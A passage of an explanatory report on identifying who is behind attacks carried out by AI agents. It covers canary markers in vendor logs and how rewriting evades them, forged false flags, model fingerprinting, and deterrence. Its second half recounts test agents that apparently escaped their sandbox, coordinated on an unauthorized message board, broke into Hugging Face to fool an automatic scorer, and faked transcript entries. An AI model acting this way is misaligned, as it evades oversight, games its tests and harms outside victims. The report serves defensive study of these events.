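The table below gives the results with five markers (k = 5). In the last two columns, the operator has rewritten what the agent reads. The rewrite is general in the second-to-last column and targets the features on the researchers' list in the last.

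| Setting | Markers required (m) | False matches | Recovered | After general rewriting | After targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 10.6% | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 3 | 1.5% | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

"Recovered" is the share of marked sessions that the search found, and "false matches" is the share of unmarked sessions that it listed. Requiring more markers reduces both. For web pages, requiring all five markers instead of four cut false matches from 10.6 to 2.0 percent and recovery from 96.9 to 86.3 percent.

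False matches are more common than a simple calculation would suggest. In the cyberattack tests, the classifier found an average of 6.3 of the 28 possible features in an unmarked session, so each feature appeared about 22.5 percent of the time. If the features were independent, the chance of finding at least four of a given five would be:

**5 × 0.225⁴ × 0.775 + 0.225⁵ ≈ 0.0105**

That is about 1 percent, but the researchers measured 3.6 percent. The features seem to occur together, as they plausibly would on real pages (a news site is likely to have photographs, for example). A vendor therefore has to measure the false-match rate on its own traffic rather than calculate it from how common each feature is.

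The cyberattack results are the least certain because they rest on only 28 marked sessions, so the 96.4 percent in the table means 27 of them. Chocron and colleagues discarded any marked page on which their classifier found none of the planted features, which would tend to raise the recovery rate. In both the web and cyberattack tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones. This gave the classifier more text in which to find features, and the researchers did not compare examples of equal length. The conversation results come from a much larger sample, but a language model wrote the conversations, and real ones may differ.

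### When the operator rewrites what the agent reads

General rewriting had little effect on recovery for web pages and cyberattacks, and a moderate effect for conversations. Targeted rewriting was far more damaging. It cut recovery in conversations from 96.4 to 19.2 percent, so the search missed about four out of five marked sessions. Recovery fell much less for web pages, probably because a page repeats its purpose in its menus, headings and text, while each conversational marker appeared in a single message.

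Using more markers makes marked sessions easier to recover. With nine markers in a conversation and a threshold of four, 47 percent of marked sessions could still be recovered after targeted rewriting. Lowering the threshold to two raised the figure to 92 percent, but a lower threshold also produces more false matches.

Chocron and colleagues argue that rewriting harms the operator's own agent because the markers are part of what the agent needs to understand. Their tests give some support for this. In a test with nine markers, targeted rewriting more than doubled the length of the messages and removed 28 percent of the names and 27 percent of the numbers. Losing that many numbers would presumably make an agent bad at fraud. In the cyberattack tests with seven markers, the agent's success rate fell from 31 to 9 percent.

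The evidence that rewriting degrades the agent's work is less clear at k = 5, the setting in the table. In the cyberattack tests, the agent succeeded slightly more often with targeted rewriting (25.0 percent) than without it (21.4 percent). That is a difference of one success in 28 sessions, too small to show that rewriting helps or hurts. For conversations, the researchers measured the loss of names and numbers only with nine markers, so we don't know what an operator would have to give up to bring recovery down to 19.2 percent.

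An operator could also try to have its agent avoid marked material. Because the operator doesn't know which features the authority chose, the agent would also have to discard a lot of unmarked material, including 84 percent of conversations in one test and 46 percent of web pages in another. This is stronger evidence that evasion would hurt the operator, since few scams could work while ignoring most of their victims' replies.

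### A search through 10,000 sessions

Even a false-match rate of 1.5 percent can produce many false matches, because the vendor is searching many sessions for a single one. If 10,000 sessions were active during the time window and one belonged to the agent, the search would list about 150 innocent sessions, or about 1,060 with the web setting in the table.

A stricter search works better. With nine markers in a conversation and a threshold of six, the researchers recovered 79.0 percent of marked sessions, with a false-match rate of 0.20 percent. Each search would then give the vendor a list with about 20 wrong sessions. In about 79 of 100 searches, the list would also contain the right session, but the vendor couldn't tell from the match alone whether it did.

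Twenty candidates is few enough for a person to review. If the victim reported a fraud, for example, the reviewer could rule out sessions in which the agent was writing software. But suspending all 20 accounts automatically would be a serious mistake. A large vendor might have a million sessions active at once, and the same rate would then give about 2,000 wrong candidates.

The time window therefore matters as much as the markers. If the authority knows the time to within a minute instead of ten, the vendor will probably have far fewer sessions to search. If the agent comes back, the authority can also plant a different set of markers. If the errors in the two searches were unrelated, each of the 20 wrong candidates would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of matching again, so usually none would be left. The right session would appear on both lists about 62 percent of the time. In practice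 the errors would be somewhat related, because a session that naturally contains many of the listed features is more likely to match any selection of them.

Exact strings avoid most of this trouble. The authority could plant a random code alongside the semantic markers, since adding one takes almost no effort and a careless operator may fail to filter it out.

### What the method assumes

The protocol works only if a vendor hosts the model, because a privately hosted model leaves no outside log to search. Chocron and colleagues reply that even capable attackers often use hosted models, as GTG-1002 did with Claude. This is a fair point about recent attacks, but an operator that expects vendors to run these searches would have one more reason to host its own model.

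The vendor must also have kept the text that went into the model, along with the time and the account. If it deleted the text after an hour, an authority that asks the next day is too late. For markers of meaning, the vendor must also build and run the classifiers. One of the two methods the researchers tested uses the model's internal signals, which the vendor would have to save for the length of the search.

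Finally, the vendor has to cooperate. The authority often won't know which vendor an agent uses, so it has to ask all of them. If none of them finds a match, the agent may use a vendor that didn't take part, or the search may have missed it. The vendor must also be honest and keep the request secret from the operator. Because a search covers many customers' private sessions, Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorized parties, keep a record of them, and review any match before acting on it.

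If all this works, the authority has identified an account, but that account may be stolen or belong to the victim of a prompt injection. Unlike a signature, the method also leads to the session, so the vendor can read what the operator asked for and what the agent read before it caused harm. The shop needed this evidence to choose between its four explanations.

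## Evidence from tools and habits, and how it is forged

Most victims have no signed requests or vendor logs to examine, so analysts also compare an attack with earlier ones. If several attacks have enough in common, analysts treat them as the work of one group and give it a name. But an attacker can imitate or steal another group's tools.

### How analysts group attacks

Analysts usually look for similarities of five kinds, and unrelated attackers might share any of them:

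| Clue | Example | Why unrelated attackers might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | An unusual way of deleting files | Both copied it from the same public source |
| Infrastructure | The same server | A proxy company rents it to many customers |
| Targets | Embassies in one region | Several governments want the same information |
| Working hours | Activity that stops at 6 p.m. in Moscow | Istanbul, Riyadh and Nairobi keep the same time |
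| Command habits | The same commands in the same order | Both ran the same script |

Talos, Cisco's security research arm, points out that attackers share code for the same reasons as other programmers, and that some deliberately add another group's features to mislead analysts. Rare clues are more useful than common ones. For example, a secret encryption key found in two attacks is much better evidence of a connection than a free password-guessing program.

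The group's name is only a label for attacks that look alike. To tie the group to an organization, investigators need evidence that leads to a person or an office, such as a payment, a personal email address used by mistake or an intercepted message. The payment trail provided that link in the Treasury case. Working hours and targets may suggest a government agency, but they rarely show which one. If analysts wrongly add an attack to a group, they will also blame that group's organization for it.

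### Three clues from one source

Suppose analysts suspect that Group A attacked a clinic. Before looking at the evidence, they put the odds that it did at 1 to 20. They then find three clues that also appeared in Group A's earlier attacks: a password-stealing program, an unusual way of encrypting the stolen data and a misspelled error message. Each would certainly appear if Group A were responsible, and each appears in one in ten attacks by other groups.

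If the clues are independent, each multiplies the odds by 10. The odds become 1,000 to 20, or 50 to 1, which is a probability of about 98 percent.

The analysts then discover that all three clues come from a kit sold on a criminal forum. Other groups use the kit in one in ten attacks. Anyone who uses it leaves all three clues, so together the clues multiply the odds by only 10. The odds are now 10 to 20, a probability of about 33 percent. Group A is probably innocent, although the clues themselves have not changed.

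### The forged header in Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer attacked computer systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Researchers noticed that parts of it resembled the work of several groups. On February 14, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned that someone might have planted these similarities, which had produced many leads but no conclusive attribution.

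Some of the evidence pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research blog, describes two similarities between the wiper, the component that destroyed files, and programs from Bluenoroff, a part of Lazarus. The wiper and a Bluenoroff program both overwrote files with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes. This was weak evidence, since the Bluenoroff program also renamed the files before deleting them. The wiper's Rich header, however, exactly matched one from Bluenoroff.

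A Rich header is a record that Microsoft's programming tools add to most programs built with them. It lists the versions of the tools and how many components each one produced. Identical headers would normally suggest that two programs came from the same programming setup. Kaspersky's researchers checked this by comparing the header with the rest of the wiper:

1. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's tools, and three components written in the C++ language.
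2. The wiper referred to a Windows file, mscoree.dll, that didn't exist when Visual Studio 6 came out.
3. Its startup code was of a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.
4. When the researchers built an almost identical program with Visual Studio 2010, its header listed 14 C++ components and no trace of Visual Studio 6.

The header accurately described the Bluenoroff program but not the wiper, so the attackers must have copied the header. The researchers also found another version of the wiper, uploaded from France on the day of the attack, with a genuine header. If its timestamp is right, the attackers built it at 10:42, after they had hit hotels in Pyeongchang at around 9:00 GMT. This version also lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting computers down. The researchers think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

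This discredited the best evidence against Lazarus but didn't identify the forger. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* left that question open, but noted that the attackers and a Russian-speaking group called Sofacy had both used NordVPN and a hosting company called MonoVM. Both companies sell to the public, so the overlap is weak evidence. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), American officials later blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and said it had also used North Korean IP addresses.

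### Turla's use of Iranian tools and servers

Turla, a group that analysts widely link to Russia, used another country's real tools instead of imitating them. In late 2017 and early 2018, Britain's NCSC warned about two spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus, which it had found alongside Turla's own Snake software. In a joint American and British advisory, NSA and NCSC (2019) later concluded that both tools were very likely Iranian and that their makers almost certainly didn't know Turla was using them. Anyone who found Neuron on a computer after the NCSC's warnings could reasonably have suspected Turla.

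According to the advisory, Turla had:

- broken into the Iranian hackers' own systems and taken lists of victims, passwords and the code needed to build Neuron;
- used the Iranians' control panels to send its own software to computers they had already broken into;
- installed the Iranian tools on the computers of new victims;
- searched addresses in at least 35 countries for back doors that the Iranians had left behind.

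The order of events helped the agencies tell the two groups apart. On some computers, a tool had been installed from an IP address associated with Iranian hackers, and Turla's servers connected to the tool later. A log from one victim also showed that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 IP addresses and marked some as possible back doors. If Turla had installed the back doors, or had been working closely with the people who did, it presumably wouldn't have needed to search for them.

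The forged Olympic Destroyer header contradicted the rest of the file, but Neuron really was an Iranian tool, so a victim could have examined it without error and still blamed the wrong country. To attribute the attacks correctly, the agencies needed records from many victims and knowledge of both groups' servers. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* reported that this was believed to be the first publicly known case of one state-backed group taking over a rival's infrastructure to reach more victims.

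Framing Iran may not have been Turla's main aim. Baliga and colleagues describe the operation as an attempt to hide its origin, while NSA and NCSC emphasize that it gave Turla access to more victims. Either way, a victim who retaliated against the control server would have hit the Iranians, and Turla would have lost only the use of their server.

### When many attackers use the same model

Command habits and coding style are useful evidence because they usually come from a person. When an AI agent carries out an attack, many of these habits come instead from its language model or its harness, the software that gives the model tools, passes on their results and keeps it running. Unrelated operators who use the same model or harness may therefore leave similar traces.

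*Stinging the Swarm* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents attacked a decoy industrial controller in 2,400 sessions. Every agent read data from the controller before trying to change anything, and about 92 percent of the 21,098 changes they attempted used the same number, 65,535. An analyst might reasonably attribute such a consistent pattern to one group, and in this test a single team was running the agents. But two operators who had never met might produce much the same pattern by giving the same agent the same task.

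Suppose 1,000 groups could have carried out an attack, and 200 of them use the same model. Even if an analyst identifies the model with certainty, 200 suspects remain. Similarities between that model's work and the agent's code, commands and written messages don't narrow the list further, because the model is the source of all three.

The operator still chooses the targets, pays for the accounts and makes mistakes. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) mentions one attacker who accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. The security company Palo Alto Networks learned from these that the attacker was using a DeepSeek model in a harness called Hermes Agent. The operator's working hours may also remain partly visible. An agent can work all night, but if a person has to approve each break-in, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, the approvals will probably come when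 that person is awake.

Identifying the model can also help investigators find the operator's account, because an authority searching for planted markers can start with the vendors that host that model.

### How well a defender can identify the model

Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services to identify attacking agents. One offers the passwords and keys for a set of electrical substations, but an agent must first name its model and write several documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment.

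The names were often false. Agents running on 13 of the 15 models gave the name of one particular old Claude model at least once. The researchers therefore ignored names that agents often give falsely and accepted the first plausible name that remained. This identified the right model in 84 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the decoy.

If an agent gave no plausible name, the researchers compared short sequences of letters in its writing with samples from known models. Used alone, this method was right in 36 to 54 percent of runs, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. Together, the two methods were right in 90 to 92 percent of runs.

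The researchers then told agents running on six of the models to give a false name. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95 to 8 percent, and so did the accuracy of the combined method, because it accepts any plausible name. The accuracy of comparing writing fell only from 81 to 77 percent, partly because the models, harnesses and task were not new to that method. A declared name is therefore almost worthless against an operator who expects the agent to be asked its name, while the agent's writing remains useful.

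Pasquini and colleagues identified harnesses by a different method. Some harnesses hide passwords before the model can read them, so their decoy exposed three credentials in different formats and recorded which ones the agent used. It also delayed a reply for 150 seconds to see when the harness timed out or moved on. The researchers identified the right harness out of four in 92 percent of runs.

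Other researchers have tested agents that weren't attacking anything:

- **Quiz answers.** Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, replaced the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. Asked 20 times to pick a color of the rainbow, two models always chose red and two others always chose blue.
- **Coding.** Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave agents small programming tasks. In one, a test contradicted the written instructions, and the researchers recorded how the agent dealt with this.
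- **Browsing.** Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded how agents clicked, typed and paused on Wikipedia and Amazon.
- **Network traffic.** *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports a test that identified agents from the traffic between them and their users.

| Test | Candidates | Result when the answer was among the candidates |
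|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 25 models | 99.0% correct with 10 questions |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 models | 91–99% correct, depending on the harness |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models | Average score of 73–79%, depending on the task |
| *Exposing LLM User Privacy* | Agents, not models | Average score of 82% |

The last two rows give F1 scores, which account for both missed sessions and wrong matches. Lugoloobi and colleagues' headline figure of up to 96 percent is the score for one unusually recognizable model.

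The best results come from tests in which the researchers chose the questions or tasks. The victim of an attack usually can't choose them, and an operator who recognized the test questions could tell the agent to answer at random. Yan and colleagues got 99.7 percent accuracy across four agents and seven models, using 30 answers from each, so the method doesn't depend on one harness.

Browsing habits depend heavily on the harness. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their classifier on six models in one harness and tested it on the same models in another, its average score was 10 to 21 percent, about what guessing would score. Training on both harnesses raised it to 74 percent or more. A defender therefore needs examples from the harness the attacker is using. According to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), changes to a model's instructions, randomness in its answers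 and gradual changes to the model itself can also weaken identification.

A defender will also encounter models that weren't among the candidates. In the coding tests, Wang and colleagues allowed their system to label a session "unknown". It correctly identified 71 to 76 percent of sessions from known models, but still matched 12 to 15 percent of sessions from unknown models to a known one. If those sessions were attacks, a defender would have confidently named the wrong model.

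Model habits can be forged too. Wang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a method a provider can use to train a weaker model to imitate another's behavior. A dishonest provider might do this to overcharge customers, but an attacker could use a similar method to make an agent look like somebody else's.

### Making someone else look guilty

An automatic response gives attackers a reason to forge evidence, because it lets them use the defender to harm someone else. A forged source address can make a filter block a customer, and a stolen tool or a false model name can similarly trigger a response against whoever normally uses it, even if the attack itself fails.

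Suppose a hospital automatically disconnects any supplier whose software appears in an attack. A rival could stage such an attack for $2,000 and would gain $50,000 in business if the supplier were disconnected. If the forgery has a 30 percent chance of working, the rival's expected gain is $15,000, well above the cost. If the hospital first checks the evidence with the supplier and this reduces the chance to 3 percent, the expected gain falls to $1,500, which is less than the forgery costs.

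A harsh and predictable response is therefore the most useful to a forger. Blocking every agent that seems to use a certain model is especially easy to exploit. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false model name, the agents did so in 92 percent of runs. A website that believed them and blocked the named model would have shut out its real users, while the attacker could have switched to another name.

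### Deterrence when attribution is uncertain

Deterrence works by convincing potential attackers that they will be punished. Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of what happens when the defender may punish the wrong one. They assume that:

- there are several potential attackers and one defender, who can retaliate against any number of them;
- the defender sees an unreliable signal of whether an attack happened and who did it;
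- the defender benefits from retaliating against the guilty attacker and loses by retaliating against an innocent one;
- an attacker benefits from attacking but loses if the defender retaliates against it;
- no attacker cares whether another one attacks or is punished.

The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can miss an attack, as Iran did for over a year when the Stuxnet worm was damaging its nuclear centrifuges. It can see an attack that didn't happen, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when hackers hired by the party's Michigan branch simulated a Russian intrusion. Or it can blame the wrong actor, as the Defense Department did in 1998 when it blamed Iraq for intrusions into its networks by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq at the time, and the department sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi,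 where the traffic seemed to come from.

The main result is that one attacker's aggression encourages the others. If one attacks more often, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more too.

A simplified example shows how this works. Let p be the probability that a suspect is guilty, b the benefit of punishing the right party and c the cost of punishing the wrong one. The defender retaliates if:

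**p × b > (1 − p) × c**

If b is 3 and c is 2, the defender retaliates against anyone whose probability of guilt is above 40 percent. Suppose countries A and B each attack ten times a year and leave identical evidence. Each is 50 percent likely to be responsible for any given attack, so the defender retaliates against both. If A then increases its attacks to 30 a year, B's probability falls to 25 percent and the defender stops retaliating against it. B can increase its attacks to almost 20 a year before its probability reaches 40 percent.

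Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender can't treat each adversary separately. If the United States concentrates on deterring Russia and China, other countries may attack more. Those attacks would make Russia and China less suspect and give them more opportunities to attack.

Better attribution can strengthen or weaken deterrence. Deterrence improves if the defender has fewer false alarms, or detects more attacks without making the attackers harder to identify. It can weaken if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute, or if the defender pursues too much certainty. Suppose that in the example above, the evidence always gives a 60 percent probability that A is guilty, so the defender always retaliates. A new forensic test then divides these cases into two equal groups, with probabilities of 90 and 30 percent, and the defender now retaliates only in the first. It punishes an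 innocent A in 5 percent of all cases instead of 40 percent, but a guilty A now escapes a quarter of the time, so A has more reason to attack.

The defender can do better by committing to a policy in advance. The best policy may involve retaliating less when the evidence is especially ambiguous, and it doesn't involve retaliating more after every attack. Baliga and colleagues also recommend being tougher on the adversaries that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive.

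In an extension of the model, attackers can imitate one another, and they are more likely to imitate a group that is already aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. The forged evidence against Lazarus fits this prediction, although one case is weak evidence for it. The model also assumes that attackers don't care who else gets punished, which leaves out the hospital supplier's rival, who stages an attack to get somebody else punished. Including such attackers would probably make false flags even more attractive.

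## How the agents that broke into Hugging Face were identified

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. Neither company seems to have known the agents were OpenAI's until July 20, a week after the attack ended. That day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them.

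### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, explains that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's servers. The intruder collected credentials there and spread to several internal groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. The activity came from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), and the intruder's control channels kept moving between public services.

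It was fairly easy to tell that software was carrying out the attack. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, reporting on a November talk by Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, says the security team first noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. No ordinary human attacker works like that, but many people could have been running the software.

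Hugging Face said in its notice that it didn't know which model the agents ran on. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without its usual filters against hacking. Comparing the agents' writing with samples from known models wouldn't have identified the unreleased model, because outsiders had no samples of it.

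When Hugging Face tried to analyze the log with commercial AI models, the vendors' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

A fuller reconstruction followed on July 27. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 of them took place on the first two days, before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face knew about these early actions mainly because, while trying to stop the intrusion, it had retrieved some of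 the agents' logs from an outside sandbox that the agents were using as a base.

### Whose systems the agents used

OpenAI described the agents' route in a technical report in August 2026. It passed through several systems whose owners had no part in the attack:

| System | What the agents used it for | Whom a response aimed there could have harmed |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company | A base for the attack and a relay for traffic | The customer, and other Modal customers if a block covered shared addresses |
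| An account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | Storing stolen credentials and attack files | The account's owner, and anyone who relied on the owner's files |
| Access tokens belonging to 14 Hugging Face users | Acting on Hugging Face as those users | The 14 users |
| A public screenshot service | Fetching data from other websites | The service's other users |
| Public datasets on Hugging Face | Sending commands to hijacked servers and collecting the results | Hugging Face and the people who used those datasets |

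An agent had found all 14 user tokens in a public dataset, so their owners were careless at most. Canceling a token takes up a few minutes of its owner's time, but suspending the account would lock out an innocent user and treat them as a suspect.

The visible source of a request can be misleading. The agents wrote a page that fetched data from elsewhere and displayed it, had the screenshot service open that page, and read the data from the resulting image. A website that supplied data this way would have logged a request from the screenshot company rather than from the agents.

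The control channel would have been even harder to block by address. The hijacked servers checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every few seconds, so a network filter would have registered connections from Hugging Face's servers to Hugging Face's own website.

The Modal sandbox caused the most confusion about ownership because early descriptions of the attack mentioned both this outside sandbox and the OpenAI test sandbox that the agents had escaped from to reach it. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had published an access point without a login and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform, as the software developer Willison (2026) recorded on July 28. OpenAI later gave the same account. Its report says that the application required no authentication but also that the agents had shared a key for it, though the customer was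 another victim in either case.

The sandbox was running CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, but the OpenAI agents were working on a different test, ExploitGym. An investigator who traced the attack to the sandbox would have found software for practicing break-ins, and might easily have blamed the customer and stopped looking. Hugging Face's summary also clears ExploitGym's maintainers, because OpenAI had run the test on its own systems without their involvement.

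### How the two investigations met

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | Agents break in, and the company cuts off their access on July 13 | Its agents carry out the attack unnoticed |
| July 16 | Announces the intrusion | |
| July 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| July 19 | | Receives an internal alert and starts stopping the tests |
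| July 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Reports stolen credentials to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | Announces that its models were involved |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the customer inquiry to July 16, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in early August. The July 17 date comes from OpenAI's later report. On either date, OpenAI was responsible for the attack and was asking the victim, Hugging Face, whether OpenAI itself had been harmed.

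OpenAI reached the answer from its own end, without following any traffic back from Hugging Face:

1. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory, a server from which the test agents downloaded software packages.
2. Staff traced the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert.
3. An attack file led them to the Organization 1 account, where the agents had been storing material.
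4. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account, and contacted Hugging Face.
5. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because its own intruder had taken them.
6. Hugging Face added that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account had appeared in its investigation.

OpenAI was appropriately cautious in concluding, from the matching credentials alone, that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The agents had found the login for the Organization 1 account in a public archive of leaked text, so a different intruder could have found it too and stored the credentials in the account. That would also explain why the account appeared in both investigations.

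The server name is better evidence because it pointed to a machine inside OpenAI's research systems, and few outsiders would have had a reason to use it. Someone trying to frame OpenAI could have planted the name, but OpenAI could check its agents' transcripts, which record the commands they ran and the reasoning they wrote down, and these settled whose agents had broken in.

### Containment before attribution

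Hugging Face cut off the agents, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI also began stopping its tests before it had any reason to connect them with Hugging Face. Both companies were changing systems they controlled, so a mistake about the attacker's identity would have harmed nobody else.

Hugging Face's measures may not be the only reason the attack ended. A large share of the agents' runs ended around the start of July 12, for reasons that outside investigators couldn't establish, and activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply before the company cut off access.

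Hugging Face's measures also protected only its own systems. Other agents in OpenAI's tests kept attacking OpenAI's research systems, and on July 19 they gained administrator control of a group of machines there. Finding the operator still mattered after July 13 because only the operator could switch the agents off. A canary of the kind Chocron and colleagues propose might have shortened the search if OpenAI had looked for it in its internal tests as well as in its customers' sessions.

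Even after the operator was known, it took time to find everything that needed switching off. OpenAI reported shutting down all work involving the unreleased model's family by July 23, but found another copy in light use on July 29.

### Warnings that OpenAI already had

OpenAI had known for weeks that its agents were misbehaving. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it.

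The clearest warning came on July 5. The agents had overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage, and investigators found that the agents had also taken administrator control of the server. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

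In each case, OpenAI knew the agents were its own but not what they were doing outside the company. Its report says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The staff who contacted Hugging Face on July 17 evidently hadn't connected the public announcement with the earlier trouble. Records that would let an operator recognize its own agents' work are of little use if the people reading about the attack haven't seen them.

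### Which agents took part

The best evidence about individual agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and transcripts.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the participants ran on the unreleased model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

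How willing the agents seem depends on which ones are counted. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 were at most a few percent of the total. Most of the others apparently never found the board and so never had to choose whether to join, which is why the low figure isn't reassuring.

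The investigators had to be careful about which transcripts they counted. OpenAI first gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample was bound to consist largely of participants. At a later visit they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen because they contained traces of the message board, whether or not the agent had attacked anyone. To check how much of the board's activity this collection covered, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity.

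METR also used the transcripts to correct Hugging Face's account of the motive. Hugging Face had described a single agent trying to steal the test's solutions. METR found hundreds of agents that mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and some already knew how to produce the right answer but expected the scorer to reject it. Hugging Face's account was reasonably close, given that the company could see what the agents did but not the reasoning they wrote down.

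Working out which agent did what was harder. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments on the board during its active periods. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project and realized only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. Another agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and a third was the first to run commands there. These distinctions help explain the attack but matter less for the response, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model. Stopping PHASEONE[big] would have left hundreds of others that could do the same work.

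The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent, contain faked entries that show one command when the agent ran another. In one small test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The agents were developing this trick to fool the scorer, and METR saw no sign that they meant to deceive human investigators. METR found only obvious, small-scale examples but couldn't rule out more convincing ones. Within days, these agents had learned to falsify parts of the operator's log, which is usually the best record of an agent's conduct.

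The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR didn't catch them lying but isn't confident it would have noticed if they had. These problems cast more doubt on METR's conclusions about motives than on its count of participants, which it could partly check against the messages.

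OpenAI set the investigation's dates, June 26 to July 13, and could remove confidential material from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions without a note in the text. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

### The activity in May

*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that in September an outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as May 13, two months before the attack. Other researchers agreed that this looked like an attempt to find a way in, but saw no evidence that it had succeeded.

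OpenAI had mentioned part of this in August. According to its report, on May 13 an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face token that was already public. OpenAI also reported that agents used six such tokens on May 26 and set up a relay on Hugging Face. It says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. The researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described.

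Two experts, Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed with Wiedermann-Moeller's attribution. Hegel said the activity matched the agents' known behavior "to a tee". Similar behavior alone would be weak evidence, but according to OpenAI's report, one of its agents was on Hugging Face with somebody else's token on the same day. OpenAI told Reuters that it had disclosed the May 13 event and privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller had flagged. The attribution is therefore well supported, but the purpose of the files is still an inference.

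Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching the agents in May could have prevented the July attack. That's possible, but OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering a much more serious break-in on its own server, so a smaller warning might not have changed much.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff also learned of their agents' malicious activity on RubyGems, a public software registry, only after outsiders at the Nightingale Collective had found it. An operator that has the transcripts can still miss such activity if it doesn't know where to look.

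### Whether "rogue agents" hides the company

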